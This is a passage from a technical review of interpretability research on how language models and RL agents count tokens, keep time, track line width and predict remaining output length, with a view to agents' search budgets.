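where T = 2,048. A neuron that is equally active everywhere scores zero. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second has f = 0.5, so every term in the sum equals log 2 and the score is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 0.05.

In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over successive ranges of positions, each with the same pattern slightly shifted. All ten are needed to cover every position. They fire at the same positions in prose and in code, so their activity doesn't depend on the text's content. Periodic neurons like these were the most common position-sensitive type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models had none and relied on looser patterns, such as neurons that never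 fire within a certain range and fire only some of the time outside it. A researcher examining a large model's neurons one by one may therefore not find an exact count.

Voita and colleagues also trained the smallest model with and without positional encodings. The version without them still developed strongly position-sensitive neurons, including some that fire only before or after a certain point, but no periodic ones. Periodic neurons were slow to form, absent after 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000. These comparisons show what produces the neurons, but the main experiments did not switch any of them off to test what the model would do without them.

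All of these signals measure the number of tokens, whereas the search agent's limit is on the number of searches. One transcript of 8,000 tokens might contain three searches and another nine. To count searches, the model has to recognise the searches in its transcript and add them up.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a harder problem of this type. They trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of reshufflings, then used probes and swapped activations between runs to see how the models did it. The models combined neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, in some cases after a shortcut that ruled out part of the possible orders. The study found no sign that they updated the order one reshuffling at a time. Addition can be grouped in the same way, so a model could add up eight searches in three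 rounds of pairing without keeping a running total. A researcher who looks only for a total that rises by one at each search could miss this.

### Counting towards the end of a text

Recurrent networks have a more direct way to count. They read one token at a time and carry a state vector forward, so they can add a fixed amount to some part of it at every step. The LSTM, a common type, does this efficiently. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) cite an early example from Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), who studied LSTMs for translation. The networks' hidden states contained something like a counter that went up as the network read the source sentence and down as it wrote the translation. While going down, the counter resembles a measure of remaining output length more than an elapsed count. Later studies probe current language models for this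 remaining length. Nobody had imposed a limit on the translation networks, so presumably they had learned that a translation is usually about as long as its source.

The same quantity can also come from outside. In *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the part of the network that writes the translation receives an encoding of the number of characters left. Each even-numbered entry of that encoding is

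sin((len − pos) / 10000^(2i/d)),

where len is the intended length, pos is the number of characters already written, d is the size of the vector and i indexes the frequencies. The odd-numbered entries use a cosine. A translation that is 40 characters into a length of 100 gets the same encoding as one that is 140 characters into a length of 200, since both have 60 left. This is a remaining allowance in the full sense, but a probe that found "60 left" inside this network would only be recovering its input, as with a printed counter.

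Newman and colleagues investigated what happens to a network when it has to learn where texts end. They trained pairs of networks on the same data. One network in each pair saw an end token after every training example, and the other never saw one. In the first task, an LSTM read strings made of two kinds of brackets and had to predict which kind to close next. To do this it must remember which brackets are open, but it has no need to know how long the string is. All the networks closed brackets perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. They differed on strings about ten times longer:

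| Maximum nesting depth | Training lengths | Test lengths | Score with end token | Score without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The score is how often the network gives the correct bracket more than 80 percent of the probability it assigns to closing brackets, averaged over the distances between opening and closing brackets.

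When Newman and colleagues plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation, the states clustered by which brackets were open. In the networks trained with an end token, the states also drifted from one side of each cluster to the other as the string went on, so these networks were tracking position too. On strings longer than any in training, the states moved beyond the edges of the clusters and the predictions got worse. The networks trained without an end token showed much less drift, so learning to predict the end had apparently caused the other networks to keep a count that the bracket task did not require. The experiment changed the training but did not directly alter the hidden states. It therefore establishes that training with an end token harms performance on longer strings, but only the plots suggest that the count plays a role.

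The networks trained without an end token still contained the information needed to stop correctly. A bracket string can end whenever no bracket is open, and on the long strings a linear probe detected those points with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the networks trained with an end token. Because the training strings were all long, the end token appeared only after many brackets. A network could therefore learn to stop after about 100 tokens, even though checking for open brackets was a better criterion. Stopping by length in this way is close to a stopping habit, although it depends on a count of elapsed tokens and involves no stated limit.

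The second task was to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. The networks trained on outputs of up to 22 actions and then had to produce longer ones, with the length supplied so that they didn't have to decide when to stop. LSTMs with an end token got 18 percent right, and those without one got 61 percent. The experimenters had set the end token's probability to zero, but once an LSTM with that token favoured it, the hidden state tended to stay in one place. The network then repeated its last action or produced irrelevant ones. In an earlier study by other researchers, a small recurrent network of a different type, which counts less efficiently than an LSTM, got 60.2 percent right despite having an end token. Newman and colleagues suggest that it may have done well because it was bad at counting.

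The evidence is weaker for transformers, the kind of model that now runs agents. On the same split, they scored 53 percent with an end token and 58 percent without one, and at one of the other ten length cut-offs the version with the end token did slightly better. In German-to-English translation, removing the end token made no consistent difference for either type of network, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain subtler clues to length. Later work suggests that training lengths still affect when models stop. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, describes earlier findings of translation models that stop too soon and of captioning models trained on long captions that continue after covering everything relevant.

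### Agents that keep time

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards for its actions, and some tasks reward it only for acting at the right moment. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) adapted such a task from experiments on people and other primates. The agent watches a simulated screen that flashes twice, 10 to 100 frames apart. It must then wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target.

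An agent with an LSTM learned this almost perfectly and also handled intervals it had not trained on. The main component of activity in its 128 memory cells rose between the two flashes, then fell back to its starting value as the interval ran out. After the second flash, this component's value therefore corresponds to the time left before the agent should act.

An agent with no memory learned the task too, though more slowly and less accurately. It could respond only to what was currently on the screen, so it used its own movements to track time. After the first flash, its gaze followed a fixed path across the screen, and its position on that path showed how much time had passed. At the second flash, its gaze switched to another path that led to the target. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that learned to time an interval by performing the same sequence of movements on every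 trial.

A language model agent could do something similar, because its transcript records its own actions. It might use the earlier searches in the transcript to judge how far along it is, without keeping an internal tally, at least until the harness replaces those searches with a summary.

In another variant, Deverett and colleagues left the LSTM's weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the agent. The agent learned the task as well as before. A recurrent network's state changes from step to step even without training, and the layers that read this state can learn to use the changes as a clock. So finding elapsed time in an agent's memory does not show that training produced it. The study compared several architectures but did not disable individual units.

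More recent studies borrow terms from neuroscience. Time cells fire at specific points in time, and ramping cells steadily increase or decrease their activity. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that both emerge in the recurrent networks of trained agents. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025), an agent trained to discriminate between durations had 21.0 percent time cells and 61.8 percent ramping cells. The paper hypothesizes that time cells arise from activity patterns built into state space models before training. If so, the time signal would be largely a product of the architecture, as in the untrained LSTM.

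An agent can also keep time without a running count. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent to watch a video and mark every fourth frame. The units in its LSTM oscillated with a period of four frames, and the units that most influenced the marking action oscillated most strongly. The agent still earned the maximum reward of 5 on a blank video, so its timing did not depend on the images. Frames 4 and 16 fall at the same point in this oscillation, which tracks progress through the current interval but not the total number of frames. A probe for total steps could therefore fail on these units even when the agent marks every fourth frame correctly. Pednekar and colleagues analysed activations and weights without removing any units, so their evidence that the oscillation drives the marking is indirect.

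An agent may succeed at a timed task without keeping time. In *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), an agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup and delivers it. Cooking takes between 4 and 24 steps, and nothing indicates when the soup is ready. The agent can try the oven at every step, and the network without memory did almost exactly that, starting as soon as the oven came on, whatever the cooking time. Recurrent networks with 125 or 256 memory units waited longer when the cooking time was longer. To test whether these networks used their movements as a clock, Pednekar and colleagues counted the different sequences of moves that each agent made while waiting. An agent that always moves up and down the same number of times may be counting its steps, but these agents varied their moves, which suggests that they kept time internally.

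In a harder version of the task, the agent earns less reward for taking the soup out too early or too late, and the oven signals which of up to five cooking times applies. Within the fixed amount of training, 83 percent of runs with a biologically inspired recurrent network mastered all five, compared with 42 percent of runs with an LSTM. This version is closer to tracking a budget, because the right action after a given number of steps depends on the signal. Pednekar and colleagues leave open whether an agent uses one internal clock for all cooking times or learns each separately.

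### What an elapsed count leaves out

To track its remaining budget, a model has to compare an elapsed count with a limit, as it must when it breaks lines at a fixed width. After eight searches, an agent with a limit of ten has the same count as an agent with a limit of twenty, so the count alone cannot explain why the first would start its answer while the second kept searching. Likewise, the position-sensitive neurons in OPT would fire at the same positions whether the software was going to cut the text off at 1,000 tokens or at 2,000.

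The agents that reproduced an interval or learned several cooking times combined elapsed time with a target. But their reward depended on acting at the target time, so we would expect them to act then regardless of any forecast or preference they might have. No experiment tested whether the agents would keep going if the penalty for being late were removed.

An accurate count of searches also doesn't show how an agent regards its limit. One agent may submit its answer after ten searches only because it expects to be cut off, while another may do so because it values keeping to the limit, though it is sure an eleventh search would go through. A probe for the number of searches so far would read ten in both.

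## A traced circuit that compares space left with the next word

Many old emails, source files and court rulings keep their lines to a fixed width. A language model that continues such a text has to start a new line whenever the next word would run past the edge. To do this, it must count the characters used, subtract that count from the line limit, and use the difference to decide whether to start a new line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Most earlier work on position and timing examined only the count, while this study also traced how the count leads to an action.

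### One line, worked through

The model receives text as a list of token numbers, without a view of how it looks on a page. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a passage about metals, wrapped at 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", takes nine characters with the space before it and would bring the line to 51, so the model should produce a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters, so the model should write the word.

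The model has to infer the line width of 50 from the earlier lines, because the passage doesn't give it. Each earlier line fitted within the width but would have exceeded it with the next word added. The two complete lines in the example are 49 and 47 characters long, and the next word would have brought them to 53 and 55, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" would fit even with a full stop after it. These two lines alone therefore don't make it certain that a newline comes next, and Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79.

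For larger experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku assigned high probability to newlines in the right places by the third line. Varying the width also lets researchers distinguish the number of characters already used on a line from the number left.

To find the steps in between, the researchers used a dictionary of ten million sparse features, each active on only a small share of tokens, and traced which features excited or inhibited which others. They had first tried only probes and patching, with little progress. They were probing for mixtures of quantities that the model represents separately, such as the token's position and the line width, and had not expected the width to be stored only at newline tokens. A researcher who trains a probe for "searches left" could miss a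 count that the model does keep for similar reasons.

### Adding up the characters

Each token's starting vector reflects the token's length in characters, and attention heads in the early layers add these lengths up. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy version with a single head, which starts with all its attention on the last newline and moves a fixed share, α, to each token after it. Each token contributes a vector whose length equals its number of characters. These vectors all point in the same direction, and the newline contributes nothing, so the length of the head's output is α times the number of characters in the line. With α = 0.05, the 42 characters of the worked line give 2.1. The head has no attention left to move after 1/α tokens, which is 20 in this case.

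Haiku's own heads are less precise, and they produce the estimate together. Each attends to the newline for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, it multiplies the number of tokens by their average length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short ones. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. After that, it defaults to 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of five characters. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters each, it lowers the estimate to between 10 and 35. On the worked line, its default would already be close to the true count of 42.

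The heads switch away from the newline at different points, so the sum of their outputs is more precise than any one output. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. After the second layer, probes that choose among 150 possible counts still have a typical error of about five characters, which is too coarse to tell whether nine characters fit into a space of eight. The estimate becomes more precise over the next layers.

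### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe after the second layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count with ten features, rather than as a single number along one direction. Each feature responds to a range of counts, and the ranges overlap. At the word "called", for example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 are both active. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the representation is less precise for long lines.

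The researchers also averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 percent of their variation. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, here the count, specifies a place on it, even though it bends through several dimensions. The ten features act like markers along its length.

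A curve that bends through six dimensions separates 150 counts while keeping their vectors at similar lengths. A straight line would work poorly because neighbouring counts need some minimum distance between them to be told apart despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors before most computations, which would remove much of that difference in length. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this problem but use 150 dimensions.

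The bending has a side effect, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As counts get further from a given count, their vectors become less similar to its vector, then slightly more similar again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation without a language model. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. So the ripples probably reflect how hard it is to fit many distinguishable values into a small space, and may have little to do with line-breaking itself.

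### Estimating the distance to the edge

A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the width. At each newline token, Haiku uses a partly different set of heads to compute features for the number of characters since the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line or an average weighted toward recent lines.

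At the word "called", the model has to compare a count stored at that token with a width stored at an earlier one. An attention head makes such comparisons to determine how much to read from each earlier token. It turns the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key, and reads more from tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query.

If the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. A line with 42 of 50 characters used would score 42 × 50 = 2,100. A line with 30 of 70 used would also score 2,100, although it has 40 characters left instead of 8.

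Now suppose, as a simplified version of Haiku's curve, that the model places counts and widths on a circle, at two degrees per character. A head turns the count forward by 16 degrees, or eight characters. For a count i and a width k, the dot product is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 8)).

The score peaks at 1 when exactly eight characters are left, whatever the line width. A line with 42 of 50 characters used scores 1, and a line with 30 of 70 used scores cos 64°, or 0.44.

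Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku, which they call boundary heads, that compare the current character count with the line width. They used probes to find a direction for each count and each width. In the residual stream, a count's direction is most similar to that of an equal width, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. After a boundary head transforms both, each count's direction aligns with that of a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. A randomly chosen head from the same layer produced almost no such alignment. Because of this alignment, a boundary head attends to the newline when the edge is near, at any line width.

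A single head can give the same score for two different distances. In the circular example, 5 and 11 characters left produce the same score because both are three away from eight. One of Haiku's boundary heads has a similar ambiguity between 5 and 17. The model resolves this by combining about three such heads, each with a different offset. One head's output varies most at 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 characters left, another's at 10 to 20, and another's at 5 to 15. The sum of their outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range that matters near the edge.

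### Whether the next word fits

With eight characters left, Haiku should write "tin" but break the line before "aluminum", so it also has to take the next word into account. About a third of the way through the network, some features respond to the nearness of the line's edge, whatever the next word is. Later features respond only if the likely next word is too long for the remaining space. On the "aluminum" prompt, one of these later features had the most influence on the output, raising the probability of a newline and lowering that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs were a feature for the nearness of the edge and a feature that favours the word "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

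Gurnee and colleagues then examined how the model represents the two quantities near its end, about 90 percent of the way through. Call the space left r and the length of the next token w, so the model should break the line when w > r. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so changing one hardly disturbs the other, and a single flat boundary can separate the cases that need a newline from those that do not. For the worked line, w − r is 9 − 8 = 1 with "aluminum" and 4 − 8 = −4 with "tin". (The paper writes the condition for a break as i − j ≥ 0, where i is the space left and j the length of the next token. By those definitions, it is the condition for the word to fit.)

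They fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91. This means it would rank a random place with a newline above a random place without one 91 percent of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku sometimes guesses the next word wrong.

The mechanism seems to depend on one likely word. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long and move it to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by removing the newlines from a prompt and comparing Haiku's predictions with the originals, but the two sets differed too much for the model to be using this method. They also say the flat boundary must be only a partial explanation for words that span several tokens.

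### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues deleted from a single early layer the subspace that holds the character count, and compared the effect with deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the character-count subspace did much damage only where the next token was a newline. Deleting the subspace for the number of characters left had the same selective effect.

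They then changed the count at the end of the worked line. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count, c:

a_new = a_old − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens. To keep the two counts consistent, they set the count at "also" six characters below the count at "called". Editing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

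In a similar experiment, they left the character count unchanged and replaced the model's estimate, at the last token, of how many characters were left on the line. This also controlled whether the model predicted a newline. This result is more relevant to budgets because the intervention changes the remaining allowance itself, after the model has computed it. The result would be hard to explain if Haiku broke lines based only on the number of characters already on the line.

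Only documents with wide lines contain a count of 120, so the average for 120 may also carry some information about line width. Some features also depend on more than the count. Of three that respond at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all widths, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly on lines that are nearly full. Replacing the number of characters left is less exposed to this problem, because a line of almost any width can have eight characters left.

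### Misleading the counter

If the counting heads use the last newline to mark where a line begins, another marker might disrupt their count. Gurnee and colleagues found that these heads also attend to the string "@@". In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks off a header, so a model might reasonably restart its count there. They inserted "@@" into the passage about metals without changing the length of the line. The insertion split the heads' attention between the newline and the "@@" and disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

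They repeated the test with 180 two-character strings. Most only moderately reduced the newline's probability from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}" and "||", had a much larger effect, and most of these occur in code or as separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more, as expected if these heads cause the miscount.

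The "@@" trick also works when Haiku is explicitly asked to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Haiku misjudged a piece that contained "@@", whichever order the options came in. Its answers depended on how much text followed the "@@". When that text alone was longer than the other option, Haiku correctly chose the other option as shorter. The errors seem to come from the model's estimate of length, and are not specific to predicting newlines.

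### Reproductions in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku. The broadest attempt with open models is *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a web post by two T-Tech researchers (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. The post is an informal, partial reproduction. It uses probes and studies individual features, but does not change activations to see what happens to the newlines.

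| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² for the count | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the family | 0.491 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |

Most of these models predict the line breaks fairly well, and those with a strong signal for the count have a smooth, ordered curve like Haiku's. The largest GPT-2 gets 19.7 percent of the newlines right, far below the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain which models succeed. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from the training data. Probe scores are also an unreliable guide, since the count is slightly easier to read in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-410m predicts newlines much more accurately.

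The post's results differ from the original study's in two ways. In Haiku, a linear probe already reads the count very well after the second layer, while the best layer in every open model comes later. The curve also takes up fewer dimensions in most of the open models, where three hold about 94 to 98 percent of the variation, while six hold 95 percent in Haiku. These may be real differences between the models, but the experiments also differ, since the original used widths from 15 to 150.

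Using only one line width is a more serious problem for the question of budgets, because the character count then determines the space left, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. In the two main dimensions, the curves of the stronger models complete a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. The experiment cannot show whether a full turn would take fewer characters on a narrower line.

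Other researchers have removed the count to test whether it affects behaviour. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the three main directions that hold the count at layer 5 sharply increased the error in where a model placed its line breaks, at every width tested. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width and removed the count at different stages of training. Removing it had no effect early on but did more damage as the curve formed, at about the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

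The evidence that models use such curves for other kinds of counting is weaker. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. Bracket depth and table columns lay on one-dimensional curves, indentation needed two or three dimensions, and the size of numbers had no coherent curve. Swapping the main directions between tokens with different values made probes much less accurate, but the paper did not test whether it changed what the models wrote.

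They suggest that simple curves appear when a model can read the value more or less directly from the token. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this idea well, because it depends on every token since the last newline and still forms a clean curve. A tally of searches would also have to combine information from many places in the transcript, so this work gives little basis for predicting what shape its representation would take.

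### Counting down to a stated length

The width of a line is implicit, whereas an agent's limit is usually stated in its instructions. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied a task closer to the agent's, in which the prompt states the length. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model nearly always writes exactly the requested number of words when that number is ten or fewer, and becomes less accurate for longer sentences.

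To find where the model stores the target length, they paired prompts that differed only in the requested length and cut off the longer answer where the shorter one would have reached its final word. They then copied activations at the token "-word" in the instruction from the shorter-target prompt into the longer-target one. The model then strongly favoured "telescope" as the next word, so the copied activations were enough to end the sentence early. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that, which suggests that information about the target had passed to later tokens by then.

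Three attention heads in layer 18, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, read from that token. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third right at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly until just before the target length. The researchers identified these heads by the size of their outputs and did not test whether removing them disrupted the model's count, so the evidence for the heads is weaker than the evidence for the stored target.

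The same heads also appear to work with lengths that the model has to infer. In one experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues used a prompt with two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. The vectors for the current position and the target length lie on matching curves here, as in Haiku. On ordinary text, probes built from the heads' outputs were active near the end of tweets, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables. This work supports the original finding more formally than the web post does, but it is not an independent replication, because two of its three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

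### How far the comparison with a budget goes

In Haiku's line-breaking example, the elapsed count is 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the remaining allowance is 8. Changing the model's estimate of that allowance changes what it does. Haiku compares the allowance with the length of the next word, rather than breaking the line whenever little space is left. A search agent with the same kind of rule would submit its answer with two searches left if the next step needed three, and continue if it needed one.

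Nobody enforces the line width, so if Haiku wrote "aluminum" after "called", the line would be 51 characters long and the model would keep writing. Haiku also loses almost nothing by breaking the line, because it can put "aluminum" on the next one. A search agent that submits its answer, by contrast, gives up whatever further searches would have found.

Haiku's behaviour changes with the space left on the line, even though there is no cut-off for it to expect. This doesn't establish a preference for stopping, because a test for one requires useful further work, and running past the edge of the line has no benefit. Haiku may just have learned that a newline comes next in text of this kind.

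Several findings favour that explanation. Chaudhari's small transformer, trained only on prediction, developed a causally important count. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model with only 70 million parameters could predict such newlines. They also found features in Haiku that respond, after a line has ended, to how much space was left on it. If a line stops eight characters short, the next word is probably long, since a short word would have fitted. Haiku can use the leftover space to predict that word after the decision to break the line has been made.

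The circuit's behavior is closest to a stopping habit, one of the four possible uses of a remaining allowance. The circuit uses the length of the next word, but it does not appear to represent enforcement or the value of continuing.

Even if a preference is only a disposition, Haiku's disposition to keep lines within the width would count as a stopping preference only if the model stayed within the limit when running past it was useful. A long web address that breaks when split across two lines would test this, but Gurnee and colleagues list links among the special cases they did not study. The result would also need careful interpretation, because wrapped documents often let long addresses run over the edge, and a model that had learned this pattern would do the same without weighing the benefit.

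The ten-word sentences are closer to an agent's budget, since a user states the limit and the model can exceed it. They still don't test for a preference, because the user wants exactly ten words and an eleventh would make the answer worse. In a better test, the user would ask for about ten words, allow more if the sentence needs them, and give the model something to say that takes fifteen. Researchers could then lower the stored target while still allowing the extra words. A model that only uses the target to plan its sentence might omit or compress some content, then add what was missing if it had the chance. A model with a strong preference for stopping would end at the lowered target even with content missing. A model with a stopping habit would do the same, so researchers would also have to vary how much the missing content matters to distinguish the two.

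## Probes that read how much of an answer is left

Most answers have no set line width or requested word count. A model solving a maths problem writes until it produces the end token. Merzouk and colleagues asked whether the model's activations indicate how far away that token is. They try to predict the remaining output length, r = T − t, at token t of an answer with T tokens. Unlike the space left on a line, r depends on text the model has not yet written, so a probe for r has to forecast the model's behaviour.

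### Length prediction for scheduling

Engineers wanted such forecasts before interpretability researchers did. A server that handles requests in order of arrival can leave many short ones waiting behind a long one. With a forecast of each answer's length, the server could run the shortest requests first.

Zheng and colleagues (2023) had the model state its expected length before answering, and Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a small separate model to predict the length from the prompt. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, point out that asking the model may affect the answer it then writes. Their method, TRAIL, reads the activations of Llama 3 8B as it writes. After each token, a small network with one hidden layer uses the vector from layer 11 to choose among ten ranges for the number of tokens left, from 0 to 512. Its average error was 2.66 times lower than that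 of a separate model that read only the prompt. But TRAIL also smooths its predictions by shifting its previous estimate down before each new reading to allow for the token just written, so part of its accuracy comes from this built-in countdown.

In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) predicted T − t, the number of tokens left, from eight middle layers of three models. They used a graph network that treats each layer as a node. On answers to 1,000 short instructions, the larger version of the network missed by an average of 9.5 tokens for Gemma 7B, 13.6 for Mistral 7B and 25.4 for Llama 3 8B. Small errors are easier to achieve on short answers, and most of the Llama answers had no more than 150 tokens. If every answer had 60 tokens, a predictor that always guessed 30 would miss by only about 15 on average. The paper doesn't compare its results with a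 constant guess like this. It also reports a relative error of 0.48 percent for Gemma, which fits an average miss of 9.5 tokens only if some answers had about 2,000 tokens left.

Errors measured in tokens are also hard to compare between studies. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, report that one predictor design was off by about 80 tokens on one combination of model and data, over 150 on another and over 260 on a third.

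Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that if a model can determine when to produce the end token, its internal states must contain information about the eventual length. This doesn't quite follow, because a model could recognise a finished answer on reaching it without having estimated the length earlier. Their method does work in practice. It predicts the length from the prompt's activations, with an average error of 110.75 tokens on their benchmark, compared with 146.42 for TRAIL. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, instead take the length signal from the small draft network that some servers use to propose tokens for the main model to check.

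### Two probes and two simple rivals

Merzouk and colleagues used probes with a single linear layer so that the probes themselves would do as little computation as possible. The Completion Length Probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts T. The Remaining Count Probe reads them at every token of the answer and predicts r, without receiving t as an input. Both read all layers at once. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 135,000 inputs, so even a linear probe can combine many weak clues.

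They compared the per-token probe with two simpler predictors. The constant-median baseline predicts the median of r on the test data at every position, since that is the best single guess by this measure. The exact countdown starts from the Completion Length Probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token written, stopping at zero. It uses no activations from the answer.

In the paper's toy example, the true counts of remaining tokens are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The countdown starts too high and gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so it is off by five at every token. The per-token probe gives 6, 3, 4 and 1, so it is off by one on average. Its estimate rises between the second and third tokens, while a countdown can only fall.

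The main experiments covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters and seven datasets. In two synthetic ones, the model counts up to a number or down from it. The others contain school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA). The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as average errors in tokens, were:

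| Dataset | Constant median | Exact countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The signal also seems to be present in larger models. On GSM8K, the per-token probe's error was 0.52 times that of the constant baseline for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.38 times for Qwen3-32B, although the Qwen3-32B result comes from a single training run of the probe.

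### How much the question gives away

The question partly determines how long the answer will be, because some questions need more steps than others. On GSM8K, the Completion Length Probe missed Llama's total length by 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for a baseline that always predicted the same length. To see how much of this improvement required the model's activations, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a regression that used only the question's length and words. It missed by 50.5 tokens, so it achieved half of the probe's improvement over the baseline (8.2 of 16.4 tokens). The error was 52.4 tokens with length alone and 52.0 with words alone, so length and words provide mostly the same information.

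The other half could still reflect a property of the question that word frequencies miss, such as how many calculations it needs. Predicting the length of a model's answer from the lengths of other models' answers to the same problem could test this. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) makes this comparison for several models. If the length of Olmo's answer predicted the length of Llama's as well as the probe did, there would be little reason to think that the probe had found anything specific to Llama. Merzouk and colleagues had answers from three models to the same questions but did not report this comparison.

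Chance limits the accuracy of any forecast made from the prompt, because the software picks each token partly at random and the same question produces answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each GSM8K question, a typical answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, not far above that. This spread limits how much a forecast can improve on the constant baseline. The probe achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement, and the surface features achieved 34 percent.

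Shi and colleagues studied this limit in more detail by having Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 user prompts 200 times. If the lengths of the answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no predictor that sees only the prompt can have an average error below about 0.8σ. The average σ was 162 tokens, so the minimum average error is roughly 130 tokens. Several quite different predictor designs had average errors close to this minimum.

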